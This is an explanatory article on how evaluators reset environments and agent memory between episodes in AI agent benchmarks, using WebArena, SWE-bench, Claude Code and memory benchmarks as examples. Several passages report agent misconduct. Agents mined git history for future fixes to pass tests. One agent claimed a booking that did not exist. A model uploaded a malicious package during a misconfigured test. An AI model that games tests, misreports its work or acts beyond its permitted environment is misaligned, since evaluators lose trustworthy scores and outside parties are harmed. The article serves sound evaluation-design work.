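# Reset rules and episode boundaries in tests of AI agents with persistent memory

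## Agents, episodes and what carries over between them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which let it work through a task in many steps, such as reading files, querying a database, running code and filling in web forms. Some of those steps make changes that remain after the task ends, and many agents also save notes for later use. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, collections of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and by convention every task begins from a clean start. A clean start is easy to arrange when the agent saves nothing and works in a disposable copy of its surroundings. If the agent keeps notes, code and files, whoever runs the test has to decide what to wipe between tasks, and two evaluators who decide differently can get different scores from the same agent.

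### A support agent and its tickets

An agent, such as one that answers a company's customer support tickets, consists of a model and a harness. The model is a trained network that turns text into text, and its numerical weights stay fixed while it works. The harness is the software that assembles the text the model reads (its context), carries out the tool calls the model requests and manages any saved memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that an evaluation of "an agent" measures the harness and the model together.

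The environment is everything outside the agent that its actions can change, here the ticket system, the order database, the payment service and the outgoing mail. A task is one job with defined inputs and a test of success, such as a ticket from a customer who wants a refund for a broken kettle. The evaluator can score the task by inspecting the environment instead of relying on what the agent wrote, checking whether the payment database holds a refund and whether the ticket system lists the ticket as resolved. Anthropic gives a similar example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the reservation database may contain no booking.

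An attempt is one try at a task. Model outputs vary, so evaluators usually make several attempts at each task. An episode is one stretch of interaction on one task, from its starting state to its scored end. The same event is often both an attempt and an episode, but evaluators count attempts at a single task and episodes across a sequence that may contain many different tasks. Monday's forty tickets form a stream when an agent handles them in order of arrival and keeps its notes from one to the next. A run is one complete pass through that stream from a stated starting state, so an evaluator who empties the notes and repeats Monday's tickets has made a second run. The episode boundary is the point between two tickets where the evaluator scores the finished episode and applies the reset rule.

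### Four things that can persist

When the kettle ticket closes, four sorts of thing may survive it.

- Environment state: the refund now sits in the payment database and the customer has an email. All of this lies outside the agent.
- Memory stores: the agent may have saved a note that damage claims need a photograph. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation shows an agent that receives a support ticket and first opens a directory with one file of customer-service guidelines and another of refund policies. Such files persist between sessions, and the agent can edit them. They belong to the agent's side.
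- Skill code: the agent may have written a short script that calculates partial refunds and kept it for reuse. *Voyager*, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, builds a whole library this way. As *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes it, a saved program for fighting zombies can call another that crafts a stone sword. A skill library also counts as agent state.
- Tool outputs: an order lookup returned a page of text. While the harness keeps that text in the context, it is agent state. If the same lookup also saved an export to disk, the export is environment state.

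An agent can change the form of a tool output when moving it into memory. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts tool outputs among the raw materials from which an agent forms memories, along with reasoning traces and feedback. A lookup result may therefore disappear from the context but remain as one line in a memory store.

### The notes file as a hard case

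Suppose the support agent keeps its notes in a plain text file, in the same working folder as the order exports and draft replies. Published rules differ on whether that file carries over to the next episode or is reset.

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, not its knowledge, and can be drawn in different places for different purposes. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly defines a language agent's environment as an external module that the agent cannot modify, which excludes prompts or working memory that it can directly modify. Both rules would put the notes file inside the agent. Read literally, they would also put the order exports in the same folder inside the agent, because it can overwrite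 them just as freely. That is awkward when the score depends on the folder's final contents.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* adds a more useful test, which is whether anyone besides the agent can write to the resource. Live Wikipedia is part of the environment because other users may edit it unexpectedly, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to is internal memory. By this test, a private notes file is agent state but becomes part of the environment once human staff edit it too. Hu and colleagues similarly list changes to a shared memory buffer among an agent's actions on its environment. *ClawGym II* (2026) instead classifies by location. Each task's environment starts from a workspace of files, directories, code repositories and running services, so a notes file in the workspace would be part of the environment regardless of who wrote it.

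Location alone doesn't settle the question for products now in use. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a session on its managed agent service starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends unless the developer attaches a memory store. The store appears as a directory inside the session's sandbox, the isolated computer where the agent works, and the agent reads and writes it with its ordinary file tools.

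The line is also blurry because an agent's surroundings can serve as memory, which Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) describe mathematically in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different observation came earlier, as a folded page corner shows that a reader once had the page open and unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about what comes next. In their navigation experiments, a simple learning agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible shortest path earned more total reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The researchers drew the path themselves, so this comparison shows that surroundings can replace internal capacity, but not that an agent can leave messages for itself. Even so, an evaluator who clears everything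 inside an agent may leave a readable record of its past in the environment.

One workable way to classify a notes file is by how it can reach the next episode. If the harness keeps the file and can feed it back to the model, the file is agent state, wherever it is stored. If it only remains in a folder that the next task inherits, it is leftover environment state, though the agent may still find it. In both cases, the evaluator has to name the file and say what happens to it at the episode boundary.

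### Notation

Three letters keep this straight. Let θ stand for the model's fixed weights, s for the agent state and x for the environment state. The harness program stays fixed as well, and only what it stores can change. An episode starts from the pair (s, x) and ends in a new pair (s′, x′), together with a score:

(s, x) → (s′, x′)

For the kettle ticket, s might be an empty notes file and x a database with an open ticket and an unrefunded order. Afterwards, s′ contains the note about photographs and x′ contains the refund. A persistence rule determines which of s′ and x′ carry over to the next episode. The evaluator replaces anything that does not carry over with a fixed starting value, s₀ for the agent or x₀ for the environment. The value of x₀ usually depends on the task, since each ticket needs its own customer and order. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional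 work, uses a similar formal split.

A rule can also pass on only part of a state. In the test sessions in *Meta-TTL* (2026), an agent attempts the same task over several episodes, and the environment resets at the start of each. Between episodes, a second model reads the history and writes new guidance, which becomes the agent's entire system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of its context). Only this guidance carries over, so the next episode starts with x₀ and the new system prompt.

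Separate letters are useful because the same visible result can have two causes. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for Minecraft agents, distinguishes a tool left in the world between two stages from a tool that the agent rebuilds after an environment reset. The leftover tool is part of x′ and makes the next stage easier for any agent that inherits it. The rebuilt tool is evidence of what the agent can do with its retained state, s′. A score based only on whether the agent has the tool would not distinguish the two cases.

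### Why ordinary benchmarks reset everything

Most benchmarks start every episode from (s₀, x₀). This matches the textbook description in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where each episode ends with a reset to a standard starting state, or to one sampled from a standard set, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended.

Resetting between tickets has strong practical advantages. Two agents tested months apart face the same tickets in the same condition, so their scores are comparable. The order of the tickets makes no difference, so an evaluator can run hundreds of them at once on separate machines. The scores are also easy to average. If the agent solves a ticket with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the share of successes estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n).

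Two common summary measures, pass@k and pass^k, assume that attempts at a task are independent and have the same chance of success, p. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, or 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, or pᵏ. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate and three attempts, all of which succeed about 42% of the time. At least one succeeds about 98% of the time. Neither formula holds if the second attempt starts with notes from the first, because p is then no longer the same for both attempts.

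Attempts can also lose their independence by accident. Anthropic found in some internal tests that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a log of past code changes, left over from earlier attempts. Shared faults can instead lower scores, as when a machine runs short of memory and several attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent.

### What independent episodes leave out

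A fully reset test only measures how an agent performs with no memory of earlier episodes. A support agent that would learn a great deal from Monday's tickets can get the same score as one that would learn nothing, or one whose notes would mislead it. The reset also hides damage that builds up gradually in the environment. If the database returns to x₀ after each ticket, it never accumulates the duplicate customer records that would have confused the agent by Thursday.

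Saved experience can raise or lower scores substantially. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts per task, with weights fixed and the environment reset each time. Some agents carried forward text written after their failures, while a comparison agent retried without it. One test used 100 shopping goals in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Reflexion, which has the agent write a reflection after each failure and read it before the next attempt, raised the share of goals solved from 39% to 55% with GPT-5.4 nano. An adapted version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps rewriting a sheet of advice, lowered the share from 50% to 39% with GLM-4.7-FlashX. In both cases the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

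One WebShop goal shows how the harm can arise. The agent with a written account of its failure never succeeded in six attempts, while the agent without one looked at a different product and succeeded on its second attempt. Bai and colleagues had all methods share the first attempt at each task, so a benchmark that scored only that attempt would have given every method the same score.

### RL² and the two meanings of "trial"

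The practice of resetting the agent and the environment at different boundaries comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and was in use well before language agents appeared. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers called its hidden state from one step to the next. The network's weights changed slowly, over training on many tasks. Within a new task the weights did not have to change, because the network received its own past actions and rewards as input and could store what it had learned in the hidden state.

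They used "trial" for a series of episodes in one fixed task. The procedure drew a new task for each trial, such as a random maze containing a target, and a new starting state in that maze for each episode. The hidden state passed from episode to episode, and the procedure cleared it before the next trial. Training rewarded the total over the whole trial, so a good agent could spend its first episode exploring and then go straight to the target. In the notation above, x returned to a starting state at every episode boundary, while s returned to s₀ only between trials.

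In their simplest experiment, the agent chose among five slot-machine arms, each with an unknown chance of paying out, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each pull was an episode. Over 100 pulls, the agent collected 78.7 rewards on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice. An agent that forgot everything after each pull could expect only about 50, since it would never know which arm was better, so nearly all of the advantage came from what the agent retained between episodes. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9 rewards, fewer than the 463.7 collected by a strategy designed by hand.

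Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied this arrangement to language models in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Their agent makes up to three attempts from the same initial state. Instead of a hidden state, it carries over readable text containing the record of its earlier attempts and its reflections on them. They kept the older terminology, in which a trial contains several episodes.

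Much other work uses "trial" differently. Anthropic and Bai and colleagues use it for a single attempt. DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reverses the *RL²* naming, as a footnote acknowledges, so that an episode is made up of several trials. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the clash by calling the whole series a "meta-episode".

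| Work | One attempt | Series of attempts | Agent's memory starts empty at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial | trial |
| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | trial | episode | episode |
| Jiang and colleagues | episode | trial | trial |
| *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* | episode | meta-episode | meta-episode |
| Bai and colleagues | trial | case | case |

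Because of this difference, the statement "memory persists across trials" is true of the agents with memory in *VRL-Bench*, where notes pass from one attempt to the next, but false of *RL²*, where the hidden state returns to its starting value at each trial boundary.

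## Resetting the environment

An environment reset returns the world outside the agent from x′, its state after an episode, to a fixed starting state x₀. For the kettle ticket, x₀ includes the database, a mail server with no message about a refund, and a working folder without the agent's draft replies. If an evaluator restores only the database, any refund message and draft replies remain for the next episode.

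The evaluator must score the task before resetting the environment, because the score often depends on state that the reset will destroy. The evaluator must then stop every program the agent started, since a script still running in the background could write to the database after the restore. Next, it replaces the changed copy of the environment with an unchanged one and loads whatever the coming task needs, such as a customer with a broken kettle. The agent also needs a working login. The software must finish starting before the agent's first action, because an agent that opens a half-started website will fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

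### Four ways to restore a starting state

Testers can reset an environment by deleting its container and starting a new one. A container is an isolated group of programs with its own file system, started from a stored template called an image. Changes go into a temporary layer on top of the image, which is deleted with the container. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used containers for working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting service GitLab and a store's administration pages. Each image held a site's code and data, so a new container restored both. They put the reset time at a few seconds to one minute, depending on the site.

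Deleting a container leaves everything outside it unchanged. Many containers keep their data in volumes, which are storage areas on the host computer that remain after the container is deleted. Any changes the agent made to outside services over the network also remain.

Copying files can take up much of the launch time. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBSERV*, explain that Docker, a widely used container program, copies a whole file when a program changes any part of it, so every launch of WebArena's shop copies a single file of several gigabytes. They switched to Incus, a container program that can copy only the changed blocks. The average launch time for the shop fell from 8.96 seconds to 1.78, and the storage for each new copy fell from 6.78 GiB to 28 MiB. The test conditions were favorable, since the machine had 128 virtual processors and the researchers launched ten containers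 in a row and timed only the last eight, when the disk cache was warm. They also describe startup as taking less than a second, but the average they measured was longer.

A website also needs time to boot after its container starts. The cut-down GitLab in ServiceNow's revised WebArena takes two to three minutes, according to the company's guide, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*.

**Virtual machine snapshots.** A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including its operating system. A snapshot saves the machine's disk and, optionally, its memory, so restoring one can bring back open windows, half-filled forms and logged-in programs. Desktop tests need this more than website tests do. According to Anthropic, for example, the scoring scripts in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, inspect files, application settings and elements of the screen. Restoring a snapshot with memory also skips booting,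 because the software resumes where it left off. Lu and colleagues get a similar benefit by cloning containers that are already running.

Snapshots have their own problems. The restored machine may have an old clock, or network connections that the other side closed long ago. A snapshot also saves whatever is on the machine, so if the evaluator takes it after a trial run and forgets to clean up, every later episode begins with the leftovers from that run.

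In a **database restore**, the site keeps running and the evaluator either reloads its records from a saved copy or runs the whole episode inside a transaction and cancels it at the end. No software has to boot, so this can be the quickest method for a small database, but it takes longer as the amount of data grows. It restores only what the database holds, which usually excludes uploaded photographs, queued emails and the site's search index. It can even miss changes inside the database. In PostgreSQL, a common database program, canceling a transaction removes the new order but doesn't turn back the counter that numbers orders. The next order therefore skips a number, and a scoring script that checks for order 1041 will reject order 1042.

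The evaluator can also generate a simulated site's contents afresh from a seed, a number that fixes every random choice. Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten such sites with 1,800 tasks in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026). Each episode opens a new browser and loads the task's own data, which contain exactly one item that meets the request. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and there is no separate server whose records need restoring.

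Simulated sites give up some realism. Chung and colleagues list what theirs lack: content that changes by itself, state that depends on the session, slow-loading pages, personalized recommendations and links to outside services. Several of these are places where a real site would keep traces of an earlier visit. A simulation can therefore have a nearly perfect reset partly because its designers left out features that are hard to reset.

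### WebArena and its successors

When the environment isn't reset before every task, edits left over from one episode can change the score of a later one. WebArena's 812 tasks, for example, include both questions and edits. One task asks when the customer last bought shampoo, and the scoring program compares the reply with a stored answer. If the agent ordered shampoo in an earlier episode, it will be marked wrong even if it reads the purchase history correctly. Leftover edits can also help an agent by completing a task before the agent starts it.

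Zhou and colleagues recognized that WebArena needed a reset and supplied one. They also pointed out that many tasks only read from the sites and so need no reset, and that restarting containers adds little to the time the models take. But an agent can still change a site during a task that only asks for information if it presses the wrong button. In WebArena's setup instructions, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of scientific software, the reset comes after all 812 tasks. Every task after the first therefore starts with the sites as the agent left them.

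Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) automated the reset in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*. BrowserGym gives many web benchmarks a common interface and includes a routine that checks the servers' addresses and passwords and restores WebArena's containers to their initial state. This routine resets the sites between agents rather than between tasks. During each agent's pass through the tasks, BrowserGym relies on a list of which tasks must come before others, so that one task's edits don't spoil another.

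Such a list covers only the edits that tasks call for, not mistakes such as a confused agent deleting the wrong repository in task 30, which could affect task 400. Two agents compared this way begin the pass with the websites in the same state, but by the middle their edits may have left the sites in different states. BrowserGym's companion software also restarts a crashed task up to three times, and if the sites keep their state between attempts, the new attempt inherits any edits made before the crash.

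Waiting for one task to finish before starting another also slows testing. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues could run up to 20 tasks at once on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a server, but the dependencies between tasks limited them to two to four on WebArena. If each of the benchmark's 812 tasks takes five minutes, running four at a time takes roughly 17 hours with no resets between tasks. With fifty separate copies of the sites and a one-minute reset before every task, it takes a little over an hour and a half, although the same resets would take about 13.5 hours if run one after another. Resetting before every task therefore saves time if the hardware can hold the copies, and Lu and colleagues ran more than 200 containers on one machine.

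Separate copies also prevent interference between agents working at the same time. Lu and colleagues describe a training setup in which several agents shared one shop, and one agent found a product in the cart that another had put there.

The version of WebArena now in circulation lets the evaluator decide when to reset the sites. El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025), in *WebArena Verified*, audited all 812 tasks and rewrote the scoring, but kept the original containerized sites. The software has a start command, which can wait until a site is ready, and a stop command, which removes its container. ServiceNow's *Environments* lists these commands without tying them to a task or a pass. An evaluator can stop and restart a site between tasks to reset it after each one, or do so once at the end of a pass, as in the old arrangement. A wrapper by Gontier, Younis and colleagues, described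 in the *WebArena Verified* entry in the AI Alliance's registry of benchmarks, uses temporary containers and allows at most four tasks at once. "Temporary" could mean that a container lasts for one task or for a whole pass. A published WebArena Verified score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says when the sites were reset.

A restart also restores less than it used to. The original images contained all of their data and used no outside volumes. In the current version, Wikipedia and the map need separate downloads of about 100 GB and 60 GB. The start commands in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026) attach the Wikipedia data as read-only, so an agent can't change it. They attach the map's data, including the database behind its website, as ordinary writable volumes. Those volumes remain when the map container is removed, so a full reset requires a separate command to clear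 and rebuild them. Few tasks have a reason to write to the map, so the risk of leftover changes is probably small.

Researchers may also be unable to set up the starting state. *Web$hell* (2026), a study of a new interface for web agents, covers only 789 of the 812 tasks because its researchers couldn't download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 required.

*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the newest successor to WebArena, has 300 tasks for 20 self-hosted applications and returns the containers to their stored data before each task. Its comparison of benchmarks lists WebArena and two close relatives, VisualWebArena and WebChoreArena, as lacking this isolation. It lists OSWorld and TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, as having it, and the office benchmark WorkArena as having it in part. Older WebArena scores and WebArena-Pro scores therefore come from different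 reset rules as well as different tasks.

### Old attempts and future fixes in git

In coding tests, it is easy to overlook Git's log of past changes, which is stored in a hidden folder beside the code. Suppose an agent repairs a bug and saves the repair as a commit, an entry in that log. The evaluator then restores the original source files. The code looks untouched, but the commit remains in the hidden folder, where the agent can find it on the next attempt and read the exact repair.

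This kind of carry-over gave Claude an unfair advantage in internal tests that Anthropic described in its 2026 guide, which doesn't quantify the effect. It can happen without a memory store, because the information stays in x while s returns to s₀. An ordinary reset prevents it if each attempt gets a new copy of the entire repository, including the hidden folder.

SWE-bench had a similar-looking problem with a different cause. The benchmark gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project, along with the project's code from before its developers fixed the bug. The project's tests then check whether the agent's fix works. However, restoring the files to an earlier version doesn't remove later commits from the git history. In September 2025, *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation*, a report on the benchmark's public issue tracker, described agents that searched those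 commits and found the developers' fix.

The fix was part of the starting state x₀, not left by an earlier attempt, so even a perfect reset would have restored it for every agent that took the test. The benchmark's maintainers had to rebuild the starting state by removing the later commits and the branches, tags and other references that lead to them.

An evaluator who sees suspiciously good results can tell the two problems apart by looking at first attempts. History from earlier attempts can't help the first agent in a fresh repository, so the advantage appears only from the second attempt on, and it disappears when every attempt gets its own copy. A future fix that is in the repository from the start raises the first attempt's score just as much as later ones, and running more attempts in clean copies repeats the error because each copy also contains the fix. The evaluator can find it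 only by inspecting the starting state or the commands the agents ran.

### What tool outputs leave behind

Tools also save data, usually to avoid repeating work. A restore that covers the files and the database can miss this data.

| Leftover | What it can carry to a later attempt | How it can make attempts fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Cached responses | The reply to a query that only an earlier attempt made | A saved error or outdated page comes back every time |
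| Search index | Titles and extracts of documents that the reset deleted | Searches miss records that the reset restored |
| Logs | Earlier commands and error messages, sometimes with output from the scoring program | The files grow until the disk is full |
| Build products | A compiled version of an earlier fix | Old compiled code runs in place of the new source |
| Package cache | A later release of the library under repair, with the fix in it | One damaged download breaks every installation |

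In one attempt, the support agent writes a help article titled "Kettle claims need a photograph". The evaluator then restores the database, which deletes the article but leaves the help site's search index unchanged, because the index is a separate file. On the next attempt, the agent searches for "kettle" and the title appears in the results. The link no longer works, but the agent can still learn from the title that kettle claims need a photograph.

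Build products left over from an earlier attempt can let an agent pass without fixing anything. Make, a standard tool for compiling programs, rebuilds a compiled file only if the source file is newer. Suppose an earlier attempt fixed the bug in the source on Tuesday and compiled it. The evaluator then restores the source with its original date from last year but doesn't delete the compiled file. Because the compiled file is newer than the source, Make doesn't rebuild it. The tests then run Tuesday's repair, although the source contains the bug again, and an agent that has changed nothing passes. If the compiled file comes from a failed attempt, it can instead cause a later agent to fail despite a correct repair in a different file.

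If the evaluator filled the package cache before testing began, the cache poses a problem similar to the one in SWE-bench. A library downloaded this year may contain the fix for a bug in a task set in 2021. If an earlier agent downloaded the library, it is carry-over, and clearing the cache removes it.

When attempts share leftover state, the joint failures that Anthropic warns of lower the score and make it look more certain than it is, because the usual standard error assumes independent attempts. If every pair among n attempts has a correlation of ρ, the true standard error is √(1+(n−1)ρ) times the usual one. With 100 attempts, a success rate of 50% and a correlation of only 0.05, it is about 12 percentage points instead of 5. More attempts on the same faulty machine barely reduce it, because they all share the fault.

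Wiping every cache before every episode is the safest rule, but it is slow if each episode has to download its packages again. A reasonable compromise is to fill the cache once with approved versions, check it for later fixes and give every attempt the same read-only copy, much as ServiceNow does with Wikipedia. Agents can't use a read-only cache to pass messages from one attempt to the next. The cache can still affect speed, as the warm disk cache did in Lu and colleagues' measurements, so an evaluator who imposes time limits should warm it before the first attempt.

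### Effects that no reset can undo

All of these methods assume that the evaluator owns the environment, but live websites belong to someone else. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report that these sites can differ between tests in layout, content, and default language, which varies by country. Chung and colleagues count 680 questions in WebWalkerQA, a benchmark about public websites. *Web$hell* dropped the questions whose pages had become inaccessible or no longer contained the evidence for the answer, which left 420. The evaluator can't restore the pages for the dropped questions, and a score on the remaining ones isn't directly comparable with an older score on the full set.

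Live sites may also keep a record of the agent. Zhou and colleagues chose self-hosted copies partly because public sites use CAPTCHAs to block automated visitors. A site that has logged fifty visits from one address may treat the next one differently, and deleting the agent's cookies won't clear the site's logs.

Messages are even harder to undo. If the support agent emails a real customer about a refund, the evaluator can restore the outgoing mail folder and send an apology, but the customer has already read the email and may reply during a later episode. Similarly, a registry can withdraw a published package but can't remove it from computers that have already installed it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test that a misconfiguration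 had connected to the internet.

The evaluator has to prevent effects like these instead of relying on a reset. The evaluator can give the agent a mail server that delivers nothing, a private package registry and a payment service with imaginary money, and can block all other traffic at the network level, outside the agent's reach. The evaluator should test the block before the agent starts, because a mistaken setting would otherwise go unnoticed until something gets out.

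If the task requires the live web, the evaluator can at least record what the agent saw there. BrowserGym's companion software can repeat an earlier run's actions and display the differences between what the agent saw then and what the site shows now. WebArena-Verified scores a run from the agent's reply and a recording of its network traffic, so an evaluator can correct a scoring error months later without access to the site. However, the recording can't serve as a starting state for a new agent, because that agent may click on something the first one never opened.

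## Resetting the agent

An agent reset returns s′ to s₀, which removes what the support agent has learned, such as the rule about photographs in its notes file. Restoring the ticket system and the order database does not remove that rule. Usually s₀ is empty, but it can contain a standard set of instructions or notes that every agent receives.

Starting a new session clears only the agent's context. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) keeps a folder of notes between sessions. When the next session starts, the harness puts the agent's whole file of general knowledge into the system prompt, along with a one-line summary of each event the agent recorded. An evaluator who relied on a new session to reset this agent would be testing one that still had much of its memory.

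### Where agent state is kept

A current agent can keep state in at least eight places. These include vector databases, which find stored text by similarity of meaning; graph databases, which store facts as a network of links; and account-level memory, which a provider saves on its own servers under a user's login.

| Place | How to clear it | How the clearing can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Start a new session | The harness resumes the old session or loads a summary of it |
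| Memory files | Give each run a new, empty folder | The harness reads a folder that several runs share |
| Vector or graph database | Create a new database for each run | A background job saves the last episode's notes after the wipe, or summaries of deleted notes remain |
| Skill library | Restore the skills folder to its starting contents | The harness also scans a second folder |
| Tools the agent wrote | Rebuild the container from its image | The program sits in a volume outside the container |
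| Edited instructions | Restore the original files | The harness also loads an instruction file from a parent folder |
| Harness settings | Start from a fixed configuration | The agent changed a setting that applies to every project |
| Account-level memory | Use a new account, or the provider's delete function | A new container signs in to the old account |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps state in many of these places. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of text that carry over between sessions: instruction files named CLAUDE.md, usually written by people, and "auto memory", notes the agent writes for itself. Auto memory is on by default, so an evaluator who changes nothing is testing an agent with memory. A setting turns it off, but the instruction files still load. Claude Code looks for them in the working folder and every folder above it,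 so a file two levels up can affect a test even if the test's own folder is empty.

If an evaluator makes a new Git worktree for each attempt, the agent gets clean source files but still has the notes from every earlier attempt. Worktrees are separate working copies of one repository, and in Claude Code they all share one auto memory folder.

Claude Code has a purge command that deletes a project's transcripts, auto memory and prompt history. Anthropic's inventory of the program's files makes clear how much remains:

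- The command doesn't touch the system's temporary folder, where some sessions leave drafts and helper scripts.
- It leaves backups and snapshots of the command-line setup, because these don't belong to a single project.
- User-wide settings, installed plugins and the separate memory of subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) are not among the items it deletes.

An automatic cleanup removes most session files after 30 days by default, but it skips auto memory.

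An update to the agent can also break a reset script. An earlier edition of Anthropic's memory guide said that Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md, the instruction file used by several other coding agents. Anthropic now lists AGENTS.md as an alternative to CLAUDE.md, so a script that deletes only CLAUDE.md may leave behind instructions that the new version loads. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) notes that such updates often install automatically and recommends recording the versions of the model, harness and tools with every result.

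Creating new locations is safer than deleting old ones, because deletion works only if the evaluator knows every place to look. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, a benchmark of scientific research tasks, set out five rules for running an agent with its memory off:

1. Create a new temporary workspace for the run.
2. Never resume an earlier session or continue this one in a later session.
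3. Share no history folders, cache folders or memory areas between runs.
4. Turn general memory off, or give the run an empty memory area if the harness has no off switch.
5. Afterwards, collect only output files, logs and measurements, and feed nothing back into a later run.

Dong and colleagues allow runs to share login credentials. This is safe if the login only gives access to the model, but not if it also brings in account-level memory. They published the rules before any results, so there is no evidence yet of how well the procedure works across their four harnesses.

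For Claude Code, a single setting moves the program's whole personal folder, so each run can have an empty one. The setting doesn't move organization-wide instruction files or the temporary folder, so a new container or virtual machine resets the agent more thoroughly. The new folders should have neutral names. In one of Microsoft's tests, the agent ran under a user account called "azureuser" and chose Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Because the account name appeared in every file path, the testers couldn't tell whether it had influenced the choice. A folder named "no-memory-run-3" could influence an agent in the same way.

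### Skill code outside the memory store

Emptying the memory database doesn't remove the support agent's script for partial refunds, because the script was never stored there. The script's location determines what the next episode's agent can do with it.

If the script is in a skills folder, the harness will probably make the model aware of it. Dong and colleagues explain that all four of their harnesses scan their skill folders when a session starts and put each skill's name and description into the context. The model then decides whether to load the rest of a skill.

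The agent may instead have installed the script as a Python package, which any later program can import. It may also have copied the script to a folder on the system path, the list of folders the computer searches for commands, so that typing the script's name runs it. The harness doesn't list packages and commands in the context, but an agent can find them by checking what is installed, as coding agents often do. A Python program that is already running also keeps its imported code in working memory, so deleting the file doesn't affect that program until it restarts.

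The reliable way to clear skill code is to stop every process and start a new container from the original image. Even then, a package survives if the agent installed it in a home folder that the evaluator keeps in a volume. The evaluator can find it by comparing the installed packages and commands with those in the original image.

Clearing the notes but not the code leaves the next agent with a tool and no explanation of it. Clearing the code but not the notes can be worse for the score. If the notes include an instruction to run a refund script that no longer exists, the agent may waste several steps looking for it.

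The effect of a leftover skill on the score is hard to predict. Dong and colleagues cite SkillsBench, an earlier benchmark in which skills chosen by people raised the mean score by 16.6 percentage points. But scores fell on 13 of its 87 tasks, and skills that the model wrote for itself did not work as well as the chosen ones. Leftover skills are usually ones that an agent wrote. Dong and colleagues therefore vary access to skills (three levels) separately from memory (on or off), and log which skills the harness offered and which the model loaded.

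### How long memory should last

An evaluator also has to decide how often to reset the agent. The right interval depends on what the test is meant to measure, and three benchmarks with similar names each use a different interval.

MemJoin empties the memory store before every attempt. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether memory leads agents to reveal private facts that no single conversation contains. Each of the 288 synthetic cases has four or five sessions. One session might mention the date of an appointment, another a booking code, and a third that the code refers to a counseling program. The memory system takes in the sessions in order and then supplies up to five records for an ordinary task that doesn't require the private fact.

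Yang and colleagues made three attempts at each case and counted it as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the complete fact. This rule is informative because each attempt starts with an empty memory store. If the store carried over, the second attempt would have two copies of every clue, and a repeated disclosure might come from the accumulated records instead of the system's usual behavior. Across six memory systems, the agent disclosed the fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% when the agent received the full conversations and zero when it received no history, so the model could not guess the facts.

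MemProbe, the test in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026), checks whether a memory system replaces outdated facts and keeps correct ones when the challenge to them is unreliable. It has 56 prepared histories, called episodes, with an average of 22 sessions and exactly four questions each. Ding and Wu create a fresh memory store for each history, feed in the sessions in order and ask the questions at the end. They don't reset the store between sessions because a fact and its correction can be in different sessions.

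The agent's memory also has to be empty before the next history, since several histories can involve the same type of fact, such as a person's current gym or the owner of a project. A gym left over from another history would look like a failure to update. Such mistakes would obscure the differences that Ding and Wu set out to find. Two of their systems, Graphiti and LangMem, scored 62.5% and 65.2% overall, which was not a statistically significant difference. But Graphiti answered 96.4% of questions about earlier values correctly, compared with 67.9% for LangMem, while LangMem did better on current values, with 80.4% against 66.1%.

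MemAudit (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *MEMAUDIT*) keeps memory throughout one simulated user's series of tasks and clears it before the next user. Each of the 50 users has 31 hidden traits, experiences and preferences, and a separate everyday task is designed to bring out each one. After the 31 tasks, a separate model tries to reconstruct the hidden facts from the memory store. Ma, Zhou and colleagues first released the benchmark as MemProbe, the name Yang and colleagues use, but it is unrelated to Ding and Wu's test.

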